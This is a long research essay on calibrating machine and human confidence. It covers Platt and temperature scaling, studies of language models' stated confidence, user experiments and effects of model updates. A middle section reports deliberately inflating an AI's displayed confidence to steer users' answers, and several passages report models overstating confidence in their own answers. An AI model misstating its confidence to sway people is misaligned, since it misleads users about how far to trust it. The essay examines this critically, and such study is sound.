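The near tie between the volunteer and the best models is misleading, because the Brier score rewards accuracy as well as good probabilities. The volunteer was right 70.5% of the time and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview 82.7%. If each had given that figure as its confidence on every question, they would have scored 0.208 and 0.143. Varying confidence from question to question improved the volunteer's score by about 0.10 and the model's by 0.04, so the volunteer seems to have been better at telling good answers from guesses, though this was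 only one person.

On research mathematics, a model's level of confidence can be far too high. Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026, *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*) had OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra list 100 open conjectures in geometric analysis that it gave itself at least a 50% chance of resolving. They removed conjectures that turned out to be already solved or badly stated, which left 87. The model's average estimate for these was 62%, but it resolved only nine (10%).

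Some of this gap probably comes from how the list was made, since a model that picks the problems it rates most highly will tend to pick ones it overrates. The model's estimates still helped rank the problems, as it resolved 4 of the 17 it had rated at 75% or higher and 5 of the other 70.

Temperature scaling can't repair estimates like these. When the only outcomes are success and failure, a higher temperature pulls a score towards 50% but never past it, and the right figures here are mostly below 25%. Platt scaling, an older method, can also shift the scores up or down. It uses log-odds, ln(p/(1 − p)), which for a two-category score is the same thing as the logit:

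corrected log-odds = b + w × stated log-odds

With w = 1 and b = −2.64, the model's average estimate of 62% becomes 10%. Its estimates in the 50s (average 52.5%) become about 7%, and those in the 80s (average 82.5%) become about 25%. The model resolved 5% of the problems in the first group and 38% in the second (three of eight). Nine successes are too few to estimate the shift precisely, and nobody knows whether the same shift would work for number theory.

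Five of the six frontier models in *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* had confidence that didn't usefully separate right answers from wrong ones, so shifting that confidence would not have helped.

### Do corrections hold for language models?

The evidence is mixed, and the encouraging results come from tests where the subject matter changed fairly little. *Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration* (2026) fitted a correction called Platt scaling on one set of questions and applied it unchanged to two others. Calibration improved for every pair of question sets, and a correction fitted on another set sometimes did better than one fitted on the set itself.

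How well a correction works on new kinds of data also depends on the confidence signal it uses. *Binary Agreement for Efficient Unsupervised Confidence Calibration of Reasoning LLMs* (2026) estimates confidence from agreement between a model's answers. When the language of the questions changed, the method had an expected calibration error of 0.08, against 0.14 for the model's raw word probabilities. A variant that used word probabilities did well on familiar data, but did worse than the raw probabilities when transferred from one set of mathematics problems to another.

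In *Beyond Post-Hoc Temperature Scaling* (2026), temperature scaling reduced a 7-billion-parameter model's overconfidence on unfamiliar data, but the model's most confident answers were still right less often than their scores implied. The paper's own method, which builds calibration into further training, matched confidence to accuracy much more closely. *CALIBER* (2026) also trains models to give better confidence scores, and its gains carried over to two unfamiliar question sets, although some miscalibration remained. Both results need independent confirmation, since researchers tend to publish methods that beat the alternatives.

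The agreement method needs no labelled answers, but the other corrections do, and some also need access to the model's internal numbers. A developer can get both, but an ordinary chatbot user has neither and would have to check a few dozen answers by hand to fit even a rough version of one of these corrections, and repeat this whenever the company updated the model.

### Correcting people

Training can also make people's confidence more accurate. Michael and colleagues cite research in which people became less overconfident after thinking about why they might be wrong or what information they lacked. Practice helps only if forecasters find out what happened. A weather forecaster who says 70% knows by the next day whether it rained, while a consultant who recommends a merger may wait years to see the result and never learn what would have happened without it. Even feedback isn't always enough,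 since Van Zant's advisors saw the outcome of every round and remained overconfident.

People who receive a human advisor's forecasts can correct them without the advisor's help. A manager who has noticed that an analyst's 90% forecasts come true 75% of the time can read them as 75%. Platt scaling also works on human forecasts, because it needs only the stated probabilities and the outcomes.

Human advisors usually have much smaller track records than machines. If 16 of an analyst's 20 forecasts come true, the estimated success rate is 80%, with a standard error of 9 points. For a classifier with the same success rate on 5,000 labelled images, the standard error is about 0.6 points. An analyst who learns that the manager always takes 15 points off their stated confidence can also add 15 before reporting, whereas a fixed classifier produces the same scores whether or not anyone corrects them.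 People may also sound surer in front of clients than in private, as Van Zant's advisors did, so a correction that fits an analyst's internal forecasts may not fit the ones given to clients.

People have an advantage under distribution shift. A doctor who moves from the hospital to the screening clinic knows that pneumonia is rarer there and can lower her estimates on the first day, whereas someone has to notice the change and correct the classifier's estimates.

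### Can users learn to correct a machine themselves?

Users who see enough outcomes may be able to make the correction in their heads. Li and Steyvers (2026), in *Learning to Trust*, tested this with 200 people recruited online. In each of 50 trials, participants watched coloured dots move for one second, then saw an AI's prediction of which colour had the most dots, with its confidence to the nearest 10%. They judged whether the AI was right, learned the answer immediately, and earned a cent for each correct judgement.

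The two colours had equal numbers of dots, so participants could do better than chance only by working out what the AI's confidence meant. Each participant saw one of four conditions, and the AI was right half the time in all of them. Its confidence was sensible in the standard condition, too high in another and too low in a third. In the reversed condition, the AI was more likely to be right when its confidence was low. Someone who fully worked out the pattern could have judged about 97% of the answers correctly.

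| AI's confidence | Participants' accuracy, trials 1–10 | Participants' accuracy, trials 41–50 |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 62% | 86% |
| Too high | 55% | 87% |
| Too low | 62% | 88% |
| Reversed | 42% | 69% |

Inflated or understated confidence hurt people's performance only during the first few dozen trials, and by the end they did as well as those who had seen the standard kind. Many people who had seen reversed confidence never recovered. In that group, 44% were still no more than 60% accurate over the last 20 trials, compared with under 15% in each of the others.

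Li and Steyvers modelled the learning with the same formula as Platt scaling. Each participant starts with some general trust in the AI (b) and some sensitivity to its confidence (w), and adjusts both after each error. At the start, the average participant treated a stated 50% as a 65% chance of being right, which fits Colombatto and Fleming's finding that people expect machines to be good. In the overconfident condition, b fell from about 0.6 to −1.9 while w rose to nearly 3, so participants went from treating a stated 60% as roughly 70% to treating it as roughly 32%. In the reversed condition, the people who didn't learn had started with beliefs much like everyone else's, but they hardly changed w after mistakes. They ended up ignoring the confidence figure and never used it in reverse.

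The experiment made learning easy because feedback was immediate, the AI's confidence separated its right and wrong answers almost perfectly, and participants had no useful judgement of their own to weigh against it. Li and Steyvers cite earlier work on how people recalibrate human advisors, but their experiment had no human advisor for comparison, so it can't show whether people learn to correct for a machine's confidence faster or slower than for a person's.

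Results were worse in a more realistic task. Li, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Overconfident and Unconfident AI Hinder Human-AI Collaboration*, asked 126 people to identify the city in a photograph with help from an AI that was right 70% of the time. Its stated confidence averaged 60%, 70% or 80%, depending on the group. Without feedback, only 29% of people with the underconfident AI and 26% of those with the overconfident one noticed the miscalibration. The calibrated AI raised people's accuracy by 12 points, compared with about 7 for the others.

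In a second experiment, with another 126 people, the researchers told participants whether the AI was overconfident or underconfident and gave them feedback in a practice phase. About three quarters then recognised the problem. But those with the overconfident AI followed its advice much less often (46% of the time instead of 70%) and rejected more of its correct answers. Their accuracy rose by 8 points, not significantly more than without the help. They had learned to distrust the AI in general, when it would have been more useful to lower its confidence figures by ten points.

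Fregosi, Vicente and colleagues (2026), in *Too Sure for Our Own Good*, found a larger difference between good and bad confidence signals. They gave 184 people 20 logic puzzles to answer alone, then let them revise each answer after seeing advice from a simulated AI. The AI was right on ten of the puzzles and described itself as highly, moderately or slightly confident. Its advice raised accuracy by 20 points when it was highly confident and right, or slightly confident and wrong. When the reverse was true, accuracy rose by 2 points.

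The study labels these cases "calibrated" and "miscalibrated", but it applies the labels to single answers, and calibration is a property of many. An advisor who says 30% and is right three times in ten is perfectly calibrated, yet the study would count each of those three correct answers as miscalibrated. The result is better evidence about sensitivity, because it shows how much people lose in cases where confidence is misleading, which even a well-calibrated advisor will sometimes produce. Everyone also saw the same puzzles in the same order, so differences in difficulty may account for part of the gap.

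The losses on the misleading cases were still large. Among people whose first answer was wrong, about 35% still had a wrong answer after correct advice given with high confidence, compared with about 86% after correct advice given with low confidence.

### Scores tuned for their effect

Engineers choose a temperature by searching for the value that makes the scores best match the outcomes. They can use the same search to optimize for anything else they can measure, including what people do after seeing the score.

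Vodrahalli, Gerstenberg and Zou (2022), in *Uncalibrated Models Can Improve Human-AI Collaboration*, trained a model on thousands of earlier interactions to predict how people would use an AI's advice. They then changed the AI's displayed confidence to improve people's final answers. In four tasks involving images, text and tables, showing the AI as more confident than it was made people's final answers more accurate and made people more confident in them.

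Inflating an AI's stated confidence can work because people move only part of the way towards advice. Suppose someone thinks an answer is 50% likely to be right and moves 30% of the way towards the AI's estimate. If the AI says 80%, they end up at 59%. If it says 100%, they end up at 65%, which is closer to the 80% that the evidence supports. The benefit may not last, since Li and Steyvers' participants learned to discount inflated confidence within 50 trials. Users who can't check the answers might go on believing the inflated figures, and anyone who fully adopts the AI's estimate would be badly misled from the start.

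Fregosi and colleagues warn that distorted confidence may be dangerous where decisions are demanding or the stakes are high. However, their results don't directly contradict the idea of making every score more extreme, which can keep the cases in the same order. Their misleading labels gave high confidence to wrong answers and low confidence to right ones.

A less misleading form of tuning adjusts the score to how confident the user already is. *Human-Aligned Calibration for AI-Assisted Decision Making* (2023) provides the theory. Suppose that an AI says 60% for two groups of X-rays of equal size. Pneumonia is present in 70% of the first group, where the doctor's own estimate is 40%, and in 50% of the second group, where the doctor's estimate is 70%. The AI is calibrated, since pneumonia is present in 60% of the X-rays overall. But a sensible doctor, whose confidence rises with both estimates,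 will be surer of pneumonia in the second group, even though it is less common there. In the paper's terms, the score is misaligned with its user, here by 70% − 50% = 20 points.

*Human-Alignment Influences the Utility of AI-assisted Decision Making* (Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez, 2025) reports an experiment in which 703 people played a card game. Players saw 21 cards from a pile of 65 and guessed whether a card drawn at random from the pile was red or black. They then saw the AI's confidence and could change their guess. In three groups, the AI's figures were perfectly calibrated, but the researchers varied which cards players saw, and so how well the players' own impressions fitted with those figures. When players' first guess was the worse bet, those in the better-aligned groups switched to the better one at least 15 percentage points more often.

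The researchers then took the worst-aligned version of the game and corrected the AI's figures separately for different levels of player confidence. This reduced the largest misalignment from 20 points to 12 and raised the share of players who ended on the better bet by about 2 points. They expect finer corrections to do more. To use the method, a hospital would have to record each doctor's estimate before showing the score, and two doctors looking at the same X-ray might see different figures. But the method fits those figures to actual outcomes, unlike the inflated scores, which deliberately depart from them.

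A reader can't tell from a score which goal its maker chose, and a company may have a reason to choose a different one. Fregosi and colleagues' participants rated the usefulness of the AI's advice on a four-point scale. Highly confident advice averaged 2.48 and slightly confident advice 1.87. The "calibrated" and "miscalibrated" cases differed less, averaging 2.21 and 2.09. A company that set its temperature by user ratings would therefore probably choose a lower one than a company that went by outcomes. At a temperature of 0.5, an X-ray with a logit of 2 gets a score of 0.98, instead of the 0.88 it would get at a temperature of 1.

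## Is a machine's percentage an objective statistic, and do people read it as one?

Readers don't know which goal a score's maker chose, and they also can't see whether "80%" is based on a count of past cases or is closer to an opinion. A well-tested classifier's percentage can be based on such a count, but a chatbot's usually isn't, and users disagree about what a chatbot's number means.

### Belief and frequency

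When a doctor says a patient has an 80% chance of having pneumonia, she is usually giving a degree of belief, which is how strongly she expects it given everything she knows. A colleague who has examined the same patient might just as sincerely say 60%. But "80%" can also be a frequency. If 800 of the last 1,000 patients with a certain X-ray pattern had pneumonia, anyone with the records can repeat the count and get the same answer.

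A frequency always belongs to a group of cases, and someone has to choose the group. Suppose 80% of the patients in a group have pneumonia. A doctor who knows this and nothing else relevant about a patient in the group should normally be 80% confident that the patient has it. If she learns that the patient has just returned from a ward with a pneumonia outbreak, her confidence should rise, but the frequency for the original group stays at 80%.

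A calibrated classifier score is a frequency in this sense. If a classifier is calibrated for a hospital's X-rays, its answer is right for about 80% of the X-rays there that score 0.8. That is the rate across all of them, and the rate for a particular kind of patient may be higher or lower.

Two calibrated classifiers can give the same patient different scores. Suppose that a particular kind of lung shadow means cancer in 90% of smokers and 70% of non-smokers, and that half of the patients with the shadow smoke. A classifier that uses only the X-ray gives all of these patients 0.8, while one that also uses smoking history gives smokers 0.9 and non-smokers 0.7. Both are calibrated, so being calibrated doesn't make a score the patient's one true probability.

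### When 80% is right overall and wrong for a group

Suppose that a hospital checks 1,000 X-rays that its classifier scored at 0.8. Most of them are from adults, and the rest are from children:

| Patients | X-rays scored 0.8 | Classifier right | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adults | 900 | 747 | 83% |
| Children | 100 | 53 | 53% |
| Everyone | 1,000 | 800 | 80% |

The score is perfectly calibrated across all patients, but a doctor who relies on it for a child will still be wrong nearly half the time. Temperature scaling can't fix this, because it applies the same correction to every patient and the score already matches the overall accuracy.

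This problem exists even in the population the hospital tested, and a distribution shift would make it worse. At a clinic where half of the X-rays scored 0.8 came from children, the classifier would be right on only 68% of the X-rays with that score.

The remedy is to count the children separately, but small groups give imprecise estimates. With 100 children the standard error is about 5 points, and with ten it would be about 16. A patient also belongs to many groups at once, as a child, an asthmatic and a recent transfer from another hospital, and narrower groups have fewer past cases to count. Philosophers call the question of which group to use the "reference class problem". A tester can report on each of several sensible groups, but still has to choose them, however many cases there are.

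### Which machine numbers are frequencies?

A machine's percentage can be computed precisely without matching how often its predictions are correct. *Beyond Predictions* (2025) describes classifier scores as mathematical outputs of a model's internal calculations. Guo and colleagues found that their 110-layer network's scores were far too high until they corrected them against outcomes.

The percentages from QCancer, a calculator built into the software of British general practitioners (GPs), have a much better claim to being objective statistics. Pálfi, Arora and Kostopoulou (2022) explain in *Algorithm-based advice taking and clinical judgement* that QCancer comes from a study of 2.5 million UK patients, which linked risk factors and symptoms to later cancer diagnoses. For the 23 invented patients in their experiment, its estimates of the chance of colorectal cancer ranged from 0.58% to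 57.23%. A GP who sees 4% can find out which group of patients that figure refers to.

The "80%" that a chatbot writes has no comparable basis unless its developers have checked such figures against outcomes. Dai and Wang (2026), in *Beyond 0–100*, asked six language models to answer questions on general knowledge, school mathematics and common misconceptions, and to rate their confidence from 0 to 100. Each model used only 15 to 28 different values, and its three most common values made up 78% to 92% of its ratings. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro gave 100 on 68% of questions and was right on 79% of those. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 most often gave 95, and 85% of the answers it rated 95 were right.

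People also favour round numbers, so bunching alone doesn't show that the figures are uninformative. When Dai and Wang raised the lower end of the scale from 0 to 60, the models' answers still clustered near the top. Every model's confidence scores separated right answers from wrong ones better on a scale from 0 to 20 than on the usual 0 to 100. The quality of a count of past cases wouldn't depend on the scale used to report it.

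Dai and Wang also report that stated confidence still helped separate right answers from wrong ones. They measured the chance that a randomly chosen right answer had a higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. The models scored between 0.74 and 0.88, where 0.5 is no better than guessing. Gemini's 0.79 is hard to reconcile with its other figures. It was right on 78% of all questions, so an answer it rated 100 was barely more likely to be right than any other. If those figures described a single pool of answers, its score could be no higher than about 0.57. Dai and Wang averaged over three sets of questions, which may explain some of the difference but probably not all of it.

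### Is stated confidence at least a degree of belief?

Two recent experiments also cast doubt on whether a machine's percentage, if it isn't a frequency, expresses a degree of belief as a doctor's does.

Degrees of belief should at least be consistent, so if exactly one of four answers is correct, their probabilities should add up to 100%. In *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026) tested six open-weight models on questions of this kind. They presented each of the four answers in turn as the model's own reply and asked how confident it was. The four figures added up to between 198% and 315% on average, depending on how they asked.

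The totals were lower, at 135% to 243%, when the same answers were presented as the user's. Presenting an answer as the model's own instead of the user's raised the average stated percentage by 18 points, and by 11 points in a smaller test of GPT-5.2. This attribution doesn't change the chance that the answer is right, but Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues suggest that a model treats having given an answer as evidence for it. People are inconsistent too, and tend to give competing explanations probabilities that add up to more than 100%.

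Kumaran (2026), in *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, argues that stated confidence mostly reflects how likely a model is to keep its answer. Models answered a question and rated their confidence. They later saw the answer again and chose whether to pass it on to an imaginary user or replace it with "I don't know". In the four models that answered without first reasoning at length, stated confidence separated right answers from wrong ones only weakly, scoring 0.51 to 0.68 on the measure that Dai and Wang used. It predicted the later choice considerably better, typically by 0.13 to 0.20. The probabilities these models computed for the answer letters were better than stated confidence at predicting correctness, at 0.62 to 0.80, and predicted the later choice about equally well.

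One objection is that if a model gives an answer whenever its confidence exceeds some threshold, confidence will predict that choice better than it predicts correctness, even if it is only a noisy estimate of the truth. To address this, Kumaran removed the part of stated confidence that the computed probabilities could account for. The remainder still predicted the choice but was close to chance at predicting correctness. This answers the objection to the extent that the computed probabilities capture the model's information about whether its answer is correct, which is less certain for models that reason at length. Four such models showed the same basic gap between predicting the choice and predicting correctness.

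Vullioud and colleagues think a human speaker's confidence is a sign of commitment. If Kumaran is right, a machine's stated confidence is a similar sign, but it lacks the penalty that makes a person's commitment informative.

The link between a model's stated and computed confidence also varies by model. In *Label Over Logic?* (2026), two small open-weight models judged whether arguments contained fallacies, and the two kinds of confidence went together fairly consistently for Qwen and less so for Gemma. Results also depend on the task. On *VIALS* (2026), a test of reading figures from life-science research, models that rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5 were right at most 30% of the time. By contrast, the reasoning models that Michael and colleagues tested gave quite informative probabilities about life expectancy.

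A tester can still get a frequency from stated confidence by counting how many answers were right. On Dai and Wang's questions, GPT-5.2 was right on 85% of the answers it marked 95. The 85% is a sound statistic about those questions, and the 95 only identifies which answers to count. But the 85% has the same weakness as the hospital's 80%, since accuracy could be much lower on one of the three sets of questions than on the others.

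### What users think a chatbot's percentage means

Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026), in *When Should I Trust This?*, interviewed eight American chatbot users, aged 16 to 29, and showed them designs in which a chatbot displayed 85% or 30% beneath its answers about a medicine. Some read the percentage as the probability that the answer was right. Others thought it was the share of the answer that was accurate, or the share that came from the source it cited. One thought high confidence meant the system had already double-checked, so she wouldn't need to. Several switched between interpretations during the interview.

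Someone who thinks 85% means that 85% of the text is accurate will look for the wrong sentence, while someone who thinks it is the chance that the whole answer is right will consider throwing the answer out. Most of the eight young people preferred percentages to labels such as "high confidence" because percentages seemed more exact, although some found them vague without an explanation of how the system had calculated them. A sample of eight can show that these readings exist, but not how common each one is.

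The same researchers then ran an experiment with 5,151 American adults. Each saw a screenshot of a chatbot answering a question about caring for a snake plant, the acceleration of a block, or the dose of a blood-pressure drug. The answer was right or wrong, and most participants also saw high or low confidence expressed as a percentage, a label, a speech bubble or a phrase.

The chatbot's confidence made little difference to how accurate people thought its answers were. On a scale from 1 (completely inaccurate) to 5 (completely accurate), they rated high-confidence answers 3.77 and low-confidence answers 3.62. Someone who read 30% as a frequency should have thought the answer was probably wrong, yet low-confidence answers still scored above the middle of the scale. Participants can't have been relying on their own knowledge of the subject, because they rated right answers only 0.15 points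 above wrong ones. The ratings combine all four formats, but the researchers found no sign that the effect of confidence level depended on the format. Before learning whether the answer was right, people trusted the chatbot slightly less when it showed a percentage than when it showed a label.

After participants learned whether the answer had been right, trust fell further among those who had seen high confidence (by 0.57 points on a five-point scale, compared with 0.41), though this may be partly because their trust started higher. The study didn't ask these participants what they thought the number meant, so it can't show whether the interviewees' different readings are related to how much people trusted the answers.

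Some people apply a cut-off to the number. In comments collected for *Large Language Models Must Be Taught to Know What They Don't Know* (2024), one user became very sceptical below 50%, another began to investigate below 45%, and a third was comfortable with anything above 40%. A cut-off is a sensible way to use a frequency if it reflects how bad a mistake would be, but these users seem to have picked theirs by feel. A person who only checks whether the figure is above 45% also treats 46% and 95% alike.

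### Do people treat machine numbers as objective?

Communication researchers use the term "machine heuristic" for the belief that machines are more objective and less biased than people. If readers apply it to percentages, a machine's 80% should carry more authority than a person's. The evidence for this is indirect. People gave machines extra credit on tasks such as recognising cities but not on sarcasm or emotions. They may have thought of machines as impartial instruments for factual questions, but the result fits equally well if they simply thought machines were more accurate on those questions.

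By contrast, an older experiment found that people discounted advice much more heavily when they thought it came from a statistical method than when they thought it came from a human expert. In *The relative influence of advice from human experts and statistical methods*, Önkal, Goodwin and colleagues (2009) asked people to forecast stock prices, then gave everyone the same advice, a single forecast and a range around it, attributed to one source or the other. The advice made both groups' forecasts more accurate and their ranges better calibrated.

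In a second study, each participant got advice from two sources. Two statistical methods had as much influence as two experts, but when there was one of each, participants paid much more attention to the expert. It isn't clear why a single statistical method did badly in the first study when a pair did well in the second. A second source may have reassured people who would have doubted just one method.

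Like Zhang's chatbot, the statistical method was compared with an expert rather than an ordinary person. Önkal and colleagues' results also predate today's AI by more than a decade, and people may think of something different when they read "statistical method" than when they read "AI". Still, the results show that calling a number "statistical" doesn't guarantee that people will give it extra weight.

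Forecasters can be reluctant to use a model's figures even when no human advisor is offered as an alternative. *Quantifying machine influence over human forecasters* (Abeliuk, Benjamin and colleagues, 2020) studied an eight-month tournament on political and economic questions, such as the exchange rate of the South Korean won. Some participants saw a model's forecast and others didn't. The study compared the two groups and estimated that people gave their own prior view an average weight of 0.86 and the model 0.14. For comparison, *A meta-analysis of the weight of advice in decision-making*, which combined 129 data sets, found that people move 39% of the way towards advice on average.

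The GPs in Pálfi and colleagues' study were much more receptive. They estimated the cancer risk of the invented patients, saw QCancer's figure and could then revise their estimates. On average, they weighted the calculator and their own judgement equally, and the calculator's influence didn't drop much when the two disagreed. The GPs weren't also shown a human colleague's figure, so the result doesn't show that they trusted the number because it was a statistic. They may have trusted it because it came from an established medical tool. The meta-analysis supports that explanation, since the strongest predictor of how far people followed advice was information suggesting how good the advisor was.

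To settle the question, researchers would need to ask people whether they regard a machine's 80% as a measurement or an opinion, then record how closely the same people follow it. Warren and colleagues studied interpretation and trust in separate groups of people, and Önkal and colleagues varied the label but did not measure beliefs about objectivity.

### What displaying confidence does

Displaying a score can change what people do even if they don't regard it as objective. In *How Displaying AI Confidence Affects Reliance and Hybrid Human-AI Performance*, Tejeda Lemus, Kumar and Steyvers had 135 people sort blurred photographs into 16 categories with help from one of three classifiers. One classifier was worse than people at the task, one about as good and one better. Half the participants saw only the classifier's top answer. The others saw every category shaded in green, with darker shades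 for higher confidence.

Displaying confidence raised the odds of a correct final answer by 14% with the best classifier, lowered them by 23% with the worst, and made no significant difference with the middle one. It also led people to switch answers more often with the worst and middle classifiers, and less often with the best. So the display made people rely more on a poor classifier, even though they learned the right answer after every photograph.

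The researchers suspect that the worst classifier's confidence misled people because it was the least calibrated, but they acknowledge that they can't separate the effect of poor calibration from that of low accuracy. The display also showed the classifier's second and third choices, which gave people more answers to switch to, so the shading may not be the only cause.

In medicine, a low confidence score may affect trust more than a high one. *Explainability and AI Confidence in Clinical Decision Support Systems* (2025) tested decision support for breast cancer and found that showing low confidence reduced users' trust compared with showing no score, while showing high confidence made no significant difference. The estimated effects were −0.16 for low confidence and +0.10 for high confidence, so they may differ less in size than the significance results suggest.

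### Two ways to misread a percentage

People can treat generated text as if it were a measurement. Someone who read Gemini's "100" as a frequency would expect no mistakes, but in Dai and Wang's tests 21 of every 100 such answers were wrong. An interviewee in Warren and colleagues' study took high confidence to mean that the system had already checked, and so would not have looked for these mistakes.

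People can also dismiss a reliable frequency as just another opinion. Suppose a doctor thinks a patient's chance of pneumonia is 50% and a classifier gives 0.9. The hospital has checked the classifier on 1,000 X-rays from similar patients and confirmed that about nine in ten patients with that score have pneumonia. If she gives the score the weight that Abeliuk and colleagues' forecasters gave their model, her estimate rises to about 56%. If she weights it equally with her own judgment, as the GPs did, her estimate rises to 70%. If she treats only patients whose chance she puts above 75%, she would leave all patients like this one untreated in either case, although nine in ten have pneumonia.

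Trusting a bad number can make someone less accurate than they would be on their own, which ignoring a good number can't do. That is a reason to be more careful with a chatbot's percentage than with a tested score. It doesn't justify treating both with the same suspicion, because the more accurate a number is than the reader's own judgement, the more the reader misses by ignoring it.

Warren and colleagues recommend that chatbots explain what their confidence figures represent and where they come from. For a classifier, such an explanation could read "right on 747 of 900 similar X-rays from adults at this hospital". A company that has never counted its chatbot's right and wrong answers couldn't write an equivalent sentence, and users could infer from its absence that the chatbot's "95%" hadn't been checked this way.

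## Does experience with one model's confidence carry over to other copies and versions?

A label such as "right on 747 of 900 similar X-rays" describes the classifier that scored those X-rays. Once the maker replaces that classifier with a new version, the count no longer describes the program in use. Human advisors change too, but usually more slowly, so what a client learns about one tends to stay useful.

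### How stable is a person's confidence?

People express confidence in much the same way from one day to the next. In *Individual consistency in the accuracy and distribution of confidence judgments*, Ais, Zylberberg and colleagues (2016) had 23 people do four tasks over 11 sessions, about 100,000 trials in all. Participants judged which of two tones was higher, which of two patches hid a striped pattern, which of two flickering patches was brighter, or which letter had flashed at a marked position, then clicked on a line that ran from "guessing" to "full certainty". Some people clicked mostly near the top of the line, some in two separate clusters, and others around the middle. On the same task, each person's pattern was almost identical on different days.

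Average confidence also carried over between tasks. The researchers built a statistical model to predict which of the 23 people had produced a given session. It was right 16% of the time using only the session's average confidence and 8% of the time using only sensitivity, compared with 4% by chance. A person's sensitivity was fairly steady within one task but only weakly related to their sensitivity on another.

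A client can therefore learn that a consultant usually sounds sure, and expect the same next month and, to some extent, on a new subject. But for each kind of question, the client has to learn again how closely the consultant's confidence is related to accuracy. The participants, however, were young adults making perceptual judgements with no audience to impress. They marked their confidence on a line without percentages, so Ais and colleagues couldn't tell whether anyone was overconfident.

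*Is There a G Factor for Metacognition?* found the same tendency in 181 people who took tests of memory, factual knowledge, visual perception and executive function (the control of one's own thinking). People who were more confident on one test tended to be more confident on the others, with correlations of 0.21 to 0.39 for all but one pair of tests. Even at 0.39, confidence on one test accounts for only about 15% of the variation in confidence on another.

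Overconfidence carries over from one task to another less well than confidence does. Li, Hale and Moore (2025), in *Is overconfidence an individual difference?*, describe the evidence that it is a stable trait as mixed. In one study, 381 baseball fans predicted the winners of ten games, solved ten reasoning puzzles and guessed ten strangers' weights, then estimated their own scores. On average they overestimated their score on the weights by 3.6 points out of ten and slightly underestimated their score on the puzzles. How far people overestimated themselves on one task only weakly predicted how far they did so on another (average correlation 0.12). They were more consistent when predicting how widely other participants' scores would vary, with a correlation of 0.68 between tasks. So a manager who has learned to take 15 points off an analyst's sales forecasts shouldn't assume that the same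 correction fits the analyst's forecasts about new staff.

Advisees can learn some of these differences from experience. In an experiment in *The role of decision confidence in advice-taking and trust formation* (2018), 46 volunteers judged which of two boxes held more dots, then heard from one of four invented advisors. Each advisor had a face and a recorded voice, and said "I'm sure" or "I think". The advisors differed in accuracy and in how well their confidence matched it. Volunteers came to value the accurate and well-calibrated advisors, even in the group that never learned the right answers.

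The paper tests the explanation that people use their own confidence in place of feedback. If someone is certain of an answer and the advisor disagrees, the advisor is probably wrong. This may be why students who got no feedback in Jones and colleagues' study did so badly at spotting an unhelpful chatbot, since they had been unsure about the questions. The method also fails when advisor and advisee make the same mistakes, because the advisor then seems most trustworthy when both are wrong. In the paper's later experiments, advisor and advisee were no longer independent, and people's trust became distorted as predicted.

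### What an update can break

An update can make a model more accurate and its users less accurate. Suppose that an assistant answers 100 questions and marks each answer either 95% or 70%. A user who would be right on 75% of either kind alone has learned to accept the answers marked 95% and to use their own judgement on the rest. The company then releases a better version:

| | Old version | New version |
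|---|---|---|
| Right answers among the 60 marked 95% | 57 | 54 |
| Right answers among the 40 marked 70% | 24 | 36 |
| Model's total | 81 | 90 |
| User's total with the old habit | 87 | 84 |
| User's total if they accept every answer | 81 | 90 |

The new model gets nine more questions right, but a user who keeps the old habit gets three fewer. The model improved on the answers this user ignores and became slightly less accurate on the ones the user accepts. Accepting every answer used to be a mistake but is now the best policy.

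Users need time to notice these changes. The fall from 95% to 90% reaches two standard errors only after about 144 checked answers. The rise from 60% to 90% on the other answers would show up much sooner, but only if the user kept checking answers they had stopped using. Li and Steyvers' participants needed a few dozen trials to recognize that an AI's confidence was inflated, even though they learned the right answer every time. Someone who gets less feedback may still be adjusting to one version when the next arrives.

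Calibration offers some protection when a model is updated. If the company had recalibrated both versions, the old one would have shown 95% and 60%, and the new one 90% on every question. A user who accepts the model's answer whenever its stated probability exceeds their own 75% accuracy would have gone from 87 right answers to 90 without relearning anything. Users can keep taking probabilities at face value after an update as long as every version is calibrated, but corrections they learned for one version's quirks may not work for the next.

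Language models' confidence figures change meaning between versions. Sun and colleagues found o1 only a third as overconfident as GPT-3.5, so anyone who applied a correction learned on GPT-3.5 to o1 would have distrusted it far too much. Models released under the same name can also differ, as the two Gemini 3.1 models did on ConfidenceBench. *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* found that confidence figures were mainly useful for identifying the model that produced them. Similarly, average confidence was the most recognisable feature of Ais and colleagues' participants. People keep this trait for months or years, whereas a chatbot's may change with its next release.

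New versions come out quickly. In papers from 2026 alone, Jones and colleagues tested OpenAI's GPT-5, Dai and Wang tested GPT-5.2, and Khaitan and colleagues tested GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra. Someone who had carefully worked out how often GPT-5 was right when it gave 95% confidence may have had to start again twice by the time GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra came out. A hospital that runs its own classifier can delay an update until it has tested the new version, but a chatbot's users often can't.

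A chatbot's confidence can also change within a single version. Tests by Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues and by Dai and Wang showed that it depends on how the question is asked and also varies by chance. Wording affects people too, as Van Zant's experiments showed. But a classifier with a fixed input, such as an X-ray, has no wording to respond to, so what a doctor learns about it stays valid as long as the version and the mix of patients stay the same.

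### When two copies agree

People who doubt one advisor often ask another. If the two make mistakes independently, their agreement is strong evidence. Suppose a patient has a 50% chance of having pneumonia, and two doctors who are each right 80% of the time both diagnose it. Each diagnosis multiplies the odds by 0.8/0.2 = 4, so the odds rise from 1:1 to 16:1, a probability of 16/17, or about 94%.

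A second opinion from a copy of the same classifier, given the same X-ray, is bound to agree with the first. It adds no evidence, so the odds stay at 4 to 1 and the probability at 80%, however many copies agree.

Most pairs of advisors fall between these extremes. Let ρ be the correlation between two advisors' mistakes, which is 0 if they are independent and 1 if the advisors always fail together. With independent mistakes, both are right with probability 0.64 and both wrong with probability 0.04. Correlation adds 0.16ρ to each, so the chance that an agreed answer is right is

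(0.64 + 0.16ρ) / (0.68 + 0.32ρ)

Suppose two models are each right 80% of the time on a yes-or-no question. If their errors were independent, they would be right 94% of the time when they agreed. If their errors have a correlation of ρ = 0.5, that falls to 0.72/0.84, or 86%. Two human doctors with the same accuracy wouldn't reach 94% either, because they learn from similar textbooks and look at the same blurred image.

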